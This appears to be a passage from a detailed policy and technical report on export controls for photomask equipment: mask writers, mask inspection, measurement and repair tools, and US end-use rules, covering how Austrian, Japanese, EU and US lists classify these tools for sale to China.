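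DUV masks may fall outside this rule. A Bureau of Industry and Security chart of the rules on foreign-made goods has an equipment list that leaves out 3B001.g and 3B001.h masks and the masks and blanks in 3B991, but not 3B001.q masks. The list probably belongs to the footnote 5 rule. If so, that rule would not require a US licence for a Japanese mask shop to send a DUV phase-shift mask to a footnote 5 factory, though the shop would still need a Japanese licence if the mask was for a logic chip.

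Enforcement depends heavily on the mask shop, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a mask which chip it prints. The shop has the pattern data and knows the wavelength and the films. It can usually recognise a memory chip, because most of the pattern is the same small cell repeated, so a buyer would struggle to pass off a processor as DRAM. Recognising an AI processor among other large logic chips is harder, and the shop may have to rely on what the customer says.

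## Mask writers

A Chinese mask shop that cannot import a finished mask may still be able to make it with a good enough mask writer. The Wassenaar list controls mask writers under entry 3.B.1.f.3, which is 3B001.f.3 in US and EU law. The entry covers the multi-beam writers from IMS and NuFlare and the better single-beam ones, but leaves out many laser writers and older electron-beam machines. It has no higher tier for the newest machines, so the same rule applies to a writer for 45 nm chips and one for the most advanced EUV masks. Officials in Austria and Japan therefore have to distinguish between them when they decide on licences.

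### How the three kinds of writer work

Most single-beam writers use a variable-shaped beam. An electron gun illuminates a plate with a square opening, and lenses project the image of that opening onto a second plate, which also has an opening. A deflector shifts the image so that only part of it passes through, which sets the size and shape of the beam that reaches the mask. The machine flashes this shape onto the resist (a "shot"), moves the beam and forms the next shape. One writer from around 2000 could make shots up to 2 micrometres square. It positioned them with three sets of deflectors, each covering a smaller area than the last, while the mask moved continuously underneath.

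In a multi-beam writer, a plate full of holes splits a broad beam into an array of narrow ones. Each narrow beam then passes a pair of electrodes on a beam-blanking chip. A voltage on the electrodes bends the beam so that it hits a metal stop instead of the mask. Lenses shrink the array onto the resist, where each beam exposes one small square at a time. The machine can give a square part of the full dose, which moves the edge of the printed shape by a fraction of the square's width. The array sweeps over the entire pattern area regardless of how much there is to draw.

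A laser writer typically splits ultraviolet light into several beams, switches each on and off, and sweeps them across the plate in stripes. Some models instead project small images from a chip covered in movable mirrors. Laser writers are fast, and light does not leave electric charge in the resist as electrons do. But the width of a focused spot, measured at half its peak brightness, cannot be much less than

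w = 0.51 × λ / NA

The diffraction limit for a laser writer with 248 nm light and a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.9 is about 140 nm, so mask shops reserve laser writers for coarser layers and for jobs such as the second exposure of a phase-shift mask.

### Why intricate masks take longer

A single-beam writer has to make every shot in turn, so its writing time is roughly

T = N × (D/J + t)

where N is the number of shots, D is the dose the resist needs (electric charge per unit area), J is the current density of the beam, and t is the time the beam needs to settle between shots. For a multi-beam writer, the time depends on the area A and the total current I of all the beams:

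T = A × D / I

The number of shots does not appear in the second formula, which is why intricate patterns do not slow a multi-beam machine.

Suppose the pattern fills 104 by 132 mm, the largest area a standard scanner can use, and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. The machine figures below are round assumptions. The single beam delivers 1,000 amperes per square centimetre, so each flash lasts 0.1 microseconds, and the beam then needs another 0.1 microseconds to settle. The multi-beam array delivers 1 microampere in total. At full current it would write the pattern in 3.8 hours, but it has to keep some current in reserve and turn round at the end of each stripe, so assume it takes two and a half times as long.

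| Pattern | Shots | Single beam | Multi-beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lines, one shot per 320 by 500 nm | 86 billion | 4.8 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Dense corrected shapes, one shot per 120 by 120 nm | 950 billion | 53 hours | 9.5 hours |

The single-beam machine is faster for the plain pattern but more than five times slower for the dense one. Working around the clock, it could write about three dense masks a week, compared with 17 for the multi-beam machine. A mask shop without multi-beam writers could still make dense masks, but it would need five or six single-beam machines to match the output of one multi-beam machine.

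Long exposures also make accuracy harder to maintain. If a quartz mask warms by a twentieth of a degree during two days of writing, part of the pattern could shift by 3.5 nm.

A more sensitive resist speeds up writing but makes fine shapes less regular. The encyclopedia article *Electron-beam lithography* gives a dose of less than 10 microcoulombs per square centimetre for one commercial mask resist. At 10 microcoulombs, about 62 electrons land on a square 10 nm wide, and that number varies by around 13% by chance, compared with 4% at 100 microcoulombs, where about 620 land. Makers of advanced masks therefore accept slow resists, which makes a strong beam more valuable. The dense mask in the example would take nearly four months to write at 10 amperes per square centimetre, the current density of the writer from around 2000.

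Research machines are slower still, because many draw with a fine point. nanoHUB's *ECE 695 Nanometer Scale Patterning and Processing* (2016), a set of university lecture slides, describes one that exposes at most 25 million points a second. Exposing half the area of the example mask in 20 nm steps would take this machine about eight days, not counting the time to move the mask.

### What the entry covers

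In the eCFR, 3B001.f.3 applies to equipment "specially designed" for mask making that uses a "deflected focused electron beam, ion beam or 'laser' beam". The machine must also meet at least one of two performance tests:

- a spot size smaller than 65 nm together with an image placement error of less than 17 nm; or
- a second-layer overlay error of less than 23 nm on the mask.

The EU list had the same figures in January 2022, according to EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's database of legislation.

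Spot size here means the full width of the beam at half its maximum intensity. Image placement error is the distance between where a feature lands on the mask and where the design puts it. Second-layer overlay error is the misalignment between two patterns written on the same mask, such as the chromium pattern of a phase-shift mask and the area that the shop exposes afterwards.

The entry defines both kinds of error as "mean + 3 sigma", the average error plus three times the standard deviation. A machine with an average placement error of 3 nm and a standard deviation of 4 nm has a total of 15 nm and meets that part of the test. If the standard deviation is 5 nm, the total is 18 nm and the machine does not meet it.

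A scanner shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size, so 17 nm on the mask becomes about 4 nm on the wafer. That tolerance was tight for older chips but is loose for multi-patterning, where the masks have to match one another to within a few nanometres.

Entry 3B001.f.3 gives no method for measuring these figures and, unlike the entry for scanners, has no technical notes defining its terms. A supplier and a licensing official could therefore disagree about a machine close to the limit, for example over whether to measure its performance before or after software corrects for known errors.

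### Which current writers need a licence

The entry clearly covers multi-beam writers. The beams of NuFlare's MBM-3000 are 12 nm wide, and IMS's first production machines used beams of about 20 nm. Both companies' machines write masks whose features must be placed to within a few nanometres. A multi-beam writer focuses each beam and deflects it, both to switch it off and to follow the moving mask, so a supplier would have only a weak argument that an array of 262,000 beams is not "a" deflected focused beam.

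JEOL's *JBX-3050MV Electron Beam Lithography System* describes a single-beam writer for chips of the 45 to 32 nm generations, with a position accuracy of 10 nm or better. If the average offset added 6 nm, the total would still be below the 17 nm limit. Spot size is harder to apply to a variable-shaped beam, because the machine changes the size for every shot. But a 32 nm line is 128 nm wide on the mask, and the shapes that correct it are narrower, so the smallest shot should be under 65 nm. Given its accuracy, the machine would probably also meet the overlay criterion.

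Laser writers, such as Mycronic's, cannot focus light to a small enough spot to meet the spot-size test. Even with 193 nm light and water under the lens, as in an immersion scanner, the spot would be about 73 nm wide. They can therefore need a licence only because of their overlay. This is a realistic possibility, because one of their main uses in advanced mask shops is aligning a second pattern with the first. A laser writer that projects images from a mirror chip might fall outside the entry altogether, because it does not steer a focused beam.

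MEMS Exchange's *5X E-beam ASML reticle mask* gives an example of older electron-beam equipment. The American service offers researchers masks written with spots of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 micrometres, all above the limit.

| Writer | Relevant figure | Covered by 3B001.f.3? |
|---|---|---|
| NuFlare MBM-3000 (multi-beam) | 12 nm beams | Yes |
| IMS multi-beam writers | Beams of about 20 nm | Yes |
| JEOL JBX-3050MV (single beam) | Position accuracy within 10 nm | Almost certainly |
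| Mycronic laser writers | Spot cannot be below 65 nm | Only if overlay error is below 23 nm |
| Electron-beam writer with a 100 nm spot | Spot above 65 nm | Only if overlay error is below 23 nm |

Mask writers that do not meet the thresholds fall under 3B991 on the US list, which requires no licence for China. One paragraph of that entry covers electron-beam systems for mask making with any of several basic features, such as a shaped beam. Another covers ion-beam and laser mask writers that can draw lines narrower than 2.5 micrometres. The EU list has no equivalent low-level entry, so a Swedish laser writer below the thresholds is unlisted.

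### How the thresholds moved

The entry used to cover far more machines. The British list of 1994, *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, controlled beam writers for masks or wafers if they met any one of three thresholds. The US list, *Category 3* of the Export Administration Regulations, had the same three thresholds in 2001.

| | 1994 (UK) and 2001 (US) | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Spot size | Below 200 nm | Below 65 nm, with placement error below 17 nm |
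| Smallest feature | Below 1 micrometre | No test |
| Overlay | Better than 200 nm | Below 23 nm |
| Machines for writing directly on wafers | Same entry | Separate entry, 3B001.f.4 |

Wassenaar members repeatedly narrowed the definition of an advanced scanner. The British list set the threshold at a smallest feature of 0.7 micrometres in 1994, and the US list set it at 0.5 in 2001 and later 0.35. In December 2014 the members lowered it from 95 to 45 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) explained that lithography equipment and militarily important chips had both advanced.

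The members addressed mask writers a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) revised 3B001.f.3 and created 3B001.f.4 "to align the feature size metric for all lithography systems". The current figures almost certainly date from that revision. They are consistent with the new 45 nm limit for scanners, since a 45 nm line is 180 nm wide on a mask and a 65 nm spot is about a third of that width.

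The revision was a reasonable update, because by 2015 the old limits covered machines that could not make masks for any advanced chip. But it also removed most laser writers from control. Under the old limits, a laser spot of 140 nm met the 200 nm test, and almost any laser writer for chip masks could draw features smaller than a micrometre. The electron-beam writer with a 100 nm spot was also listed under those limits, but now it usually is not.

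Under the same American rules, the Bureau relaxed its licensing of plasma etching machines in 2015 after finding that China had equivalent ones. Wassenaar members then deleted the entry, though the United States has since added new entries for more advanced etchers. Exporters could argue for relaxing controls on mask writers on the same grounds if Chinese-built machines become good enough. Deleting or relaxing the Wassenaar entry for mask writers would require Russia's consent, but each government could still approve more sales under the existing entry.

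### Research tools, used machines and upgrades

A research tool for drawing directly on wafers can also write masks, so a buyer might try to avoid 3B001.f.3 by ordering one. 3B001.f.4 closes most of this gap by covering electron-beam machines for direct writing that have a beam of 15 nm or less, or an overlay error below 27 nm. Good research tools have beams a few nanometres wide, so they need a licence too.

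Some machines still fall outside both entries. A wafer-writing tool with a 30 nm beam and a 30 nm overlay error meets neither test in f.4, and f.3 does not apply because the tool is not specially designed for mask making. An electron microscope with a lithography attachment might also fall outside them, because the supplier could say that it was designed for taking pictures, even if its beam is very fine. Such machines are too slow for commercial production, but they could help a laboratory learn to make masks, or write a few masks for a military chip that needs only a few wafers.

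Used mask writers need the same licence as new ones, although many from the early 2000s no longer meet the control thresholds. For example, one with a placement error of 20 nm could be exported to China without a licence under the list. It could make masks for older chips, but would be too inaccurate for the tightest multi-patterning and usually too slow for dense patterns.

US rules are also looser for listed mask writers already in China than for machines that coat EUV mirrors, which need a US licence even for transfers within China. For mask writers, the eCFR refers to the ordinary country chart, which governs exports and re-exports. One Chinese company could therefore sell a listed writer to another without a US licence under the list, unless a condition of the original licence or an end-use rule forbade it. Few writers are American, so the conditions that Austria and Japan attach to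 their own licences matter more.

An upgrade can make a machine meet the control threshold after delivery. If a supplier exports a writer with a fine beam and a placement error of 19 nm, then offers a kit that reduces the error to 15 nm, the kit may well count as a specially designed component of a listed machine. If the upgrade is software, it may fall under another US entry, 3D002, which covers programs specially designed for using listed writers.

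A mask shop can also improve its writer without buying anything from the supplier. Charge that builds up in the resist is one of the largest causes of placement error in electron-beam writers, because it deflects later shots. The shop can write a test mask, measure how far each feature has moved and shift the pattern data in the opposite direction. This involves no export, so it needs no licence. But the shop needs a very accurate measuring tool, and the method cannot remove errors that change randomly from one mask to the next.

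### Parts for writers

As with pellicles, a supplier cannot avoid the control by shipping a listed mask writer in pieces. Whether an individual part needs a licence depends mainly on what else it can be used for.

The beam-blanking chip is the clearest case for requiring an export licence even for spare parts. It has hundreds of thousands of holes with separately controlled electrodes, has little use outside a multi-beam writer, and is one of the hardest parts to copy. The plate that divides the broad beam is similar and should also need a licence, even as a spare.

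An electron source is harder to classify. JEOL's machine uses a lanthanum hexaboride crystal, which gives off electrons readily when hot, and many electron microscopes use the same kind of source. The US exemption for components already used in less strictly controlled products probably covers a standard source, but not one developed only for a listed writer. EU law does not state this exemption explicitly, so Austrian officials have more discretion.

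Some parts of a mask writer may be listed separately. The electronics that steer the beam use fast digital-to-analogue converters, and 3A001 covers the fastest of these. A writer also has to measure the position of its stage very precisely, usually with lasers, and 2B006 covers some position-measuring systems. In its 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security adjusted one threshold in 2B006 to match the one for scanners. Ordinary vacuum pumps, power supplies and computers are much easier to buy. A Chinese developer can therefore obtain many parts abroad, but it probably has to make its own blanking chip and combine everything into a machine that stays accurate for hours.

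### Why Austria and Japan decide most cases

Only IMS and NuFlare sell multi-beam writers on the established market, so Austrian and Japanese officials control most of the supply. JEOL is also based in Japan. The United States requires a licence to send a listed writer to China and reviews applications under its ordinary policy, which generally favours civilian buyers. However, it has no large electron-beam supplier of its own. It can influence the Austrian and Japanese governments through diplomacy, or extend its rules to foreign-made machines.

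A refusal by Austria or Japan works only if the other country also refuses. If Austria refused a Chinese mask shop's order for an IMS machine and Japan let NuFlare sell it a similar machine, the shop would still get a multi-beam writer, and IMS would lose the sale. Because mask writers are on the Wassenaar list, Japan should receive notice of Austria's refusal, but it could still approve NuFlare's sale.

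Governments normally keep individual licensing decisions confidential, and outsiders cannot tell from the technical thresholds how they treat different machines. An official could reasonably approve a single-beam writer for a shop that makes masks for car chips and refuse a multi-beam writer for one that supplies an advanced factory, even though both applications would carry the same code, 3B001.f.3. The two governments can also exert control through servicing, since these machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts.

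## Mask inspection, measurement and repair tools

After the mask writer draws the pattern, the mask shop looks for flaws, checks that each shape is in the right place and repairs what it can. The United States and Japan both list tools that inspect EUV blanks and masks. The United States applies only its lowest level of control to tools that inspect DUV masks, and neither Japan nor the European Union is known to list them. Chinese factories print with DUV, so the DUV tools matter most to them today.

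### What each tool finds or fixes

A blank inspector detects pits, bumps and particles before the shop writes a pattern on the blank, which takes hours. Most of these machines scan a laser across the surface and collect the light that a flaw scatters. An actinic blank inspector works in much the same way but uses EUV light. Flawless areas of the mirror reflect the light away from the camera, so a flaw shows up as a bright dot on a dark background. The machine also records each flaw's position, which the shop needs to hide the flaw under the absorber.

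A patterned mask is harder to inspect because the machine must distinguish flaws from the intended pattern. If the mask carries several copies of the same chip, the machine can compare one copy with another, which is called die-to-die inspection. This is quick, but it misses any error that appears in both copies, such as a mistake in the pattern data. It also cannot work on a mask with a single chip, and a large AI processor can fill the whole exposure area, leaving no room for a second copy. For those masks, the shop uses die-to-database inspection, in which a computer calculates the expected image from the pattern data, including blur and rounded corners, and compares it with the real image.

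Either method involves a lot of data. With pixels 40 nm wide, the largest standard pattern area (104 by 132 mm) contains about 8.6 trillion pixels. To finish in three hours, the machine has to process nearly 800 million pixels a second. Even at one false alarm per trillion pixels, an engineer would have about nine to review.

An actinic review microscope, such as Carl Zeiss's AIMS, measures how much each flagged spot changes the width of the printed line to determine which spots matter. It examines one small area at a time, so it cannot replace an inspection tool.

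The shapes on a mask can all be perfectly formed and still sit a few nanometres from where the design puts them. A placement tool measures this error by finding the edges of selected features with a microscope while lasers track the position of the stage that carries the mask. If the features on each of two masks are up to 6 nm out of place, the scanner shrinks each error to 1.5 nm on the wafer, and the two together come to about 2.1 nm if they are independent. The United States lists immersion scanners that can align two layers to within 2.4 nm, so poor masks could undo much of such a scanner's accuracy.

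In electron-beam repair, a nozzle releases a gas just above the flaw, and the beam makes the gas react only where it strikes. Depending on the gas, the reaction either etches away unwanted film or deposits new material where film is missing. A laser can instead vaporise excess chromium with very short pulses, although the size of the spot limits how fine the repair can be. Focused ion beams are finer than lasers, but the ions can lodge in the quartz and darken it, or damage an EUV mirror. Lasers can also make tiny marks inside a quartz mask, which cause the glass to swell slightly and shift the pattern back towards its proper place.

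### Why a buried defect can escape inspection

A 2 nm bump, which HOYA counts as a "killer" defect, changes the path of reflected light by 4 nm. That is about 0.3 of a wavelength for EUV light, but only about 0.02 for an inspection tool that uses 193 nm (DUV) light. The light scattered by a shallow bump grows with the square of this fraction, so this difference alone makes the DUV signal about 200 times weaker than the EUV signal. The DUV signal can easily be lost among the signals from ordinary surface roughness.

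The problem is worse for buried flaws, because DUV light loses most of its strength within the first pair of layers, while EUV light reflects from dozens of pairs. The coating process can also smooth over a bump as the stack grows. Suppose a speck on the glass raises the lowest layers by 4 nm but the top surface by only 0.5 nm. A DUV inspection tool measures the top surface, where the bump shifts the reflected light by 0.005 of a wavelength. If the layers that reflect the EUV light are raised by 1.5 nm on average, the scanner's light shifts by 0.22 of a wavelength, and the flaw may print.

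Electron-beam inspectors have the same weakness, because the electrons that form their images come from the top few nanometres of the mask. They are good at finding faults in the absorber pattern but poor at finding those buried beneath a smooth mirror surface. Large buried flaws often disturb the surface, so inspection without EUV light still catches many of them.

A chipmaker with an EUV scanner can also check a mask by printing a test wafer and looking for flaws that repeat in the same place in every exposure. This method is slow, and a Chinese mask developer without a commercial EUV scanner cannot use it.

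Actinic inspection also helps once the pellicle is on, because many EUV pellicles let through too little DUV light for a clear image but are designed to transmit EUV light. Lasertec advertises one inspection tool for both conventional masks and EUV masks without pellicles. It sells separate machines for finding buried flaws in EUV blanks and for inspecting patterned EUV masks.

### What the American list requires

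The table shows how the US list treats a shipment to China, leaving aside the rules on end use and end users.

| Tool | For DUV masks | For EUV masks |
|---|---|---|
| Blank inspector | 3B991 or 3B992: no licence | 3B002.c: licence |
| Patterned-mask inspector | 3B991.b.2.e: no licence | 3B002.c: licence |
| Review microscope | 3B991.b.2.e: no licence | Probably 3B002.c: licence |
| Placement or line-width measurement | 3B991 or 3B992: no licence | Unclear |
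| Electron-beam repair | Usually 3B991.b.2.d.3: no licence | Usually the same |
| Ion-beam repair | Usually 3B992.b.6: no licence | Usually the same |
| Wet cleaning | None by name | None by name |
| Dry cleaning | Possibly 3B993.p.3 | Possibly 3B993.p.3 |

In the eCFR, 3B002.c covers "Inspection equipment designed for 'EUV' mask blanks or 'EUV' patterned masks". It sets no limit on sensitivity or on the wavelength of the inspecting light. A crude laboratory instrument designed for EUV masks therefore needs a licence for China, as does a machine that inspects them with DUV light or electrons. The other terms match those for EUV pellicles. The requirement covers the same countries and transfers within them, and the $500 exception does not apply, even to spare parts developed for such a machine.

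The heading of 3B002 describes equipment for testing or inspecting semiconductor devices, and a mask is not a semiconductor device, so an exporter could argue that the entry does not cover mask inspection tools. Officials would almost certainly reject that argument, because it would leave 3B002.c with nothing to control.

### Japan's control matters most

The American entry directly affects KLA, whose machines inspect EUV masks without EUV light. Lasertec, the leader in actinic inspection, exports from Japan. Only one of the 23 categories that Japan added in July 2023 was for inspection, and Baker McKenzie places it at item 17 (*fu*) of METI's ordinance. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, described the category as covering defect inspection systems for mask blanks and for masks ready for exposure. Japan's control took effect about four months before the American one.

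CISTEC, a Japanese association that helps companies comply with export controls, circulated a note explaining that sales of items in the 23 categories to about 160 countries, including China, need individual licences. It said the measure is not an embargo and the government may approve a sale if it sees no risk of military use. This is formally milder than a presumption of denial, but a Japanese official would have trouble finding an ordinary commercial use for an EUV mask inspector in a country with no commercial EUV scanner.

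EU controls on tools that inspect EUV masks are less certain. The 2025 update is not known to include these tools, though the equipment added in November 2026 might. The European product most affected would be the EUV version of Zeiss's review microscope. If neither update covers it, Germany would need a national entry or an end-use rule to stop a sale.

### When one machine inspects both kinds of mask

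Lasertec's inspector handles both EUV and conventional masks, so a Chinese mask shop could honestly say that it wanted the machine for DUV masks. But a promise to use it only on DUV masks does not change its classification. The wording of the American entry is "designed for", not "designed only for", so it covers a machine that its maker developed and advertises for EUV masks, even if the machine can also inspect other masks.

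In *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), its comments on METI's draft rule, the Japanese industry body CISTEC asked how exporters should tell equipment "designed to inspect" EUV masks from equipment for ordinary blanks and masks. It wanted METI to change "designed" to "specially designed". It also suggested an accuracy threshold, partly because other governments might one day have to agree on the entry. CISTEC raised the same problem with machines that coat blanks or make pellicles for both EUV and ordinary lithography.

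The extra word "specially" could have made a large difference. In its FAQ on foreign investment in sensitive industries, *経済産業省所管の指定業種に関する FAQ* (2024), METI's investment screening office used "specially designed" to mean only products with a dedicated design. That interpretation concerns a different law, and export officials need not follow it. If they did, a "specially designed" test would exempt a machine for both kinds of mask, while a plain "designed" test would probably catch it.

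METI could have added a threshold when it revised seven of the 23 categories in 2024, but the mask inspection category is not among those listed in its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024).

A supplier could still sell a version for DUV masks only. This is easiest to defend if the hardware is different, for example if the machine lacks the optics or holder that an EUV mask needs. It is harder if the two versions are physically the same and the supplier has merely switched off the EUV mode. The American rules cover one way of switching it back on, which is a software key. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) classifies such a key under the software control code that corresponds to the hardware it unlocks. An American supplier that sold China an unlisted DUV inspector would therefore need a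 licence to later email a key that turned it into a listed EUV one.

Conversely, a customer might inspect EUV masks with a machine that its maker designed only for DUV masks. 3B002.c would not cover the machine, because the control depends on design rather than use. Both kinds of mask are 6 inches square, and a DUV inspector that works with reflected light could probably find some surface faults on an EUV mask. The machine would be a poor substitute for an actinic inspector, but it might be good enough for a laboratory learning to etch absorber patterns.

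### DUV inspectors face only the lowest level of control

Since December 2024, the US list has had four entries below the level of 3B002 that might apply to a DUV mask inspector. Two of them, 3B991 and 3B992, impose only anti-terrorism controls, which require no licence for China. The other two, 3B993 and 3B994, add a regional stability control and are subject to further rules on end use and end users.

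Entry 3B991.b.2.e fits best. It covers computer-controlled mask inspection machines with a resolution of 0.25 micrometres or finer and a precision of 0.75 micrometres or finer over at least 63.5 mm. Any machine that inspects advanced masks meets both thresholds by a wide margin. A machine that inspects DUV blanks might instead fall under 3B992.b.1, which covers optical equipment that finds flaws of 0.6 micrometres or less on wafers and "substrates" by comparing patterns. That fit is doubtful because a blank has no pattern to compare, but the licence requirement is the same under either entry.

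Neither of the stricter entries reaches these tools, because their inspection paragraphs concern wafers:

- 3B993.q.1 covers machines that accept patterned wafers at least 300 mm wide and detect defects of 21 nm or less. They must also have one of four features, such as a light source below 400 nm or more than one electron-beam source.
- 3B993.q.2 covers tools that measure a wafer's shape before exposure, or the focus and alignment of layers on it afterwards.
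- 3B994.q.3 covers optical tools for 300 mm wafers that measure film thickness or the dimensions of structures, if their software can measure non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer.

Japan made similar additions on 28 May 2025. CISTEC (2026) compares two of the new Japanese entries with 3B993.q.1 and q.2, but warns that they may not match exactly. The Japanese texts also refer to wafers. The Dutch government added measuring and inspection equipment to its national list in April 2025. Those additions almost certainly cover only wafer equipment too, because they belong to the same round of controls and the main Dutch supplier, ASML, makes measuring tools for wafers rather than masks.

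Japan's omission of DUV mask inspectors is more striking because the same revision covers software for DUV mask patterns. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), a presentation on the changes, lists programs for designing or producing these patterns, much like those in the American entry 3D993.c, as well as finished EUV masks. A Japanese company therefore needs a licence to send China software that corrects a DUV mask pattern, but the list does not require one for the machine that checks whether the finished mask matches that pattern. Further changes that took effect in February 2026 did not add mask inspectors either.

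Governments could set a sensitivity threshold for these machines. A 21 nm defect on a wafer corresponds to 84 nm on a mask, and a good DUV mask inspector finds flaws smaller than that. A threshold would separate the best machines from those that serve older factories, but imperfectly, because mask shops also use good inspectors for car and display chips. It would need to apply in the United States and Japan at the same time, because KLA and Lasertec would otherwise lose sales to each other. For now, the list usually doesn't require suppliers in either country to get a licence to ship DUV mask inspectors to China, though the buyer or the end use can trigger a licence requirement.

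### Measurement tools may be listed only through their parts

It is unclear whether a tool that measures EUV masks counts as an inspection tool. Checking the position of a feature is inspection in the everyday sense, but the American list names "inspection" and "metrology" (measurement) separately in 3B993, which suggests that 3B002.c might leave measurement out. CISTEC raised the same issue with the Japanese entry. It understood the entry to target machines that look for particles and defects, and warned METI that exporters could misread the draft as covering tools that measure the dimensions, placement or reflectivity of EUV masks.

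The answer matters less for DUV masks. A placement tool meets the technical tests in 3B991.b.2.e if officials treat it as an inspection tool, and 3B992.b.2 covers some equipment for measuring line widths and flatness. Neither entry requires a licence for China. The stricter entry for electron microscopes, 3B903, requires a licence for every country unless an exception applies. It covers microscopes for imaging chips, such as those used to copy a design, so a microscope built to measure lines on masks should fall outside it.

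The laser system that tracks the stage is a different matter, because it may be listed in its own right. Japan's entry on displacement measurement, which METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) clarified, includes systems whose uncertainty in nanometres is no more than

1.6 + 0.0005 × L

where L is the length of the measuring axis in millimetres. For an axis as long as a mask, 152 mm, the limit is about 1.68 nm. The system also has to meet other conditions, but the best placement tools work at about this level. An exporter therefore has to check the stage's measuring system as well as the complete machine. This matters most if the supplier ships the system separately, or if officials regard it as the machine's principal element.

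A Chinese mask shop whose mask writer is below the control thresholds would need a placement measurement tool to correct the writer's repeatable errors. The effectiveness of the control on mask writers therefore depends partly on whether such shops can obtain this tool, which may not need an export licence.

### Repair tools can look like mask writers

Two low-level American entries cover mask repair tools. 3B991.b.2.d.3 covers equipment for "altering masks or reticles", and 3B992.b.6 covers certain multifunctional ion-beam systems for making, repairing and analysing masks or chips. Neither entry requires a licence for China, and neither distinguishes DUV masks from EUV masks. A machine that can repair the absorber on an EUV mask may therefore need no licence, even though the machine that found the flaw does.

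An exporter of an electron-beam or ion-beam tool also has to consider 3B001.f.3, the entry for mask writers, because the low-level entries apply only to equipment that 3B001 does not control. An electron-beam repair tool steers a focused beam a few nanometres wide, well under the 65 nm limit, and can place a repair within a few nanometres of its target. On these figures it meets the performance test, so whether 3B001.f.3 covers it depends on whether repair counts as "mask making".

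There are good arguments on both sides. Repair is a normal step in making a mask, and the tool adds or removes parts of the pattern. But the entry's criterion is "image placement", which normally describes how well a writer positions features across an entire plate. A repair tool lines up with the shapes next to the flaw. The two low-level entries also suggest that the drafters saw repair as a separate activity.

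Japan's wording is more open to the stricter reading. The text in CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026), a guide to the lithography entries, covers equipment designed to be capable of making masks with an electron beam, an ion beam or laser light. It has the same numerical limits as the American entry but does not require a "deflected focused" beam.

Whether a repair tool counts as a mask writer matters most in Germany, because Zeiss supplies the main electron-beam repair tools. The EU list has an equivalent of 3B001.f.3 but none of the low-level American entries. Zeiss therefore needs a licence to sell the tool to China if German officials treat it as a mask writer; otherwise the tool is probably unlisted. Refusing a licence would hurt Chinese mask shops, because a shop that cannot repair a mask has to write it again, which can take more than two days for a dense pattern on a single-beam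 writer.

### Dry cleaning may be caught by accident

Most mask-cleaning tools are not listed. The US wet-cleaning entries in 3B001.p refer to machines that clean single wafers, so they do not apply to machines that wash masks in chemicals.

Dry cleaning is less clear, because 3B993.p.3 covers equipment for "dry surface decontamination" without specifying the surface. A mask cleaner that removes residue with plasma or ultraviolet light could fit that description, and would then face a stricter control than the machine that inspects the same DUV mask. But the heading of 3B993 refers to semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and an exporter could argue that this means only machines for wafers.

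CISTEC made a similar complaint about the Japanese draft in 2023. Its members feared that an entry on dry removal of surface contamination would cover equipment unrelated to advanced chips, including machines for cutting up finished wafers, so CISTEC asked METI to add the word "wafer". Adding that word to the American entry would resolve the question there.

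## Rules on end use, end users and foreign-made goods

An American company usually needs no licence under the control list to send China a DUV blank, a DUV mask inspector or an ordinary mask, but it may still need one because of who the buyer is or how the buyer will use the goods. If the buyer makes advanced chips, the American rules cover every product under US jurisdiction, including unlisted glass and screws. The rules affect Japanese and European goods much less, because the United States exempts most exports from close allies. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press those allies to adopt the American restrictions.

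### Supplying a factory that makes advanced chips

The main rule is § 744.23 of the US Export Administration Regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last revised the version described here in February 2025. Paragraph (a)(2) requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the item will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced-node integrated circuits.

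Advanced-node chips are logic chips that belong to the 16/14 nm generation or below or use non-planar transistors, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and dense DRAM. The test for DRAM used to be a line width of 18 nm or less. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with tests of cell size and memory density, because factories could fit in much more memory without narrowing the lines. The old test also did not cover high-bandwidth memory.

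An exporter who doesn't know whether a factory makes advanced chips still needs a licence to send it equipment, materials, software or technology in the electronics category of the list, including the DUV blanks and mask inspection tools in 3B991. An unlisted quartz plate needs a licence only if the exporter knows that the factory makes advanced chips.

By default, officials refuse licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and approve those for American and most allied ones. If a foreign product does the same job and doesn't need a licence under this rule, they instead decide case by case. That exception could help American suppliers of DUV mask-inspection machines, since Lasertec sells competing machines from Japan.

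### Whether a mask shop counts as a chip factory

The rule applies to a "facility" where advanced-node chips are produced. A captive mask shop inside such a factory is clearly part of the facility. If the shop is in a separate building, its status depends partly on how the buildings are connected. The December 2024 rule treats each building as a separate facility, but if buildings are joined so that chip production can run across them, the exporter has to treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise.

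A merchant mask shop at a separate site is a harder case. It makes masks, not chips, and most of its masks may be for older factories. But BIS interprets "facility" broadly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that the term includes places where "early-stage manufacturing steps" may occur. Mask making could be such a step, since a factory can't print the first layer without a mask. However, the answer doesn't mention mask shops, and it may refer only to early work on wafers.

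A separate mask shop probably doesn't count as an advanced chip facility just because it supplies one. BIS wrote an exception for makers of DUV masks into another paragraph of § 744.23, and that exception would achieve little if paragraph (a)(2) already covered most advanced mask shops. An exporter with a large order would still be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

Where the product ends up also matters. A mask writer stays in the mask shop, but a blank becomes part of a mask that goes on to the chip factory. If an American supplier knows that a batch of blanks is for an advanced factory's masks, officials could argue that the blanks are destined for that factory, even though they go to the mask shop first. The argument is much weaker for a mask writer or inspection tool that serves many customers.

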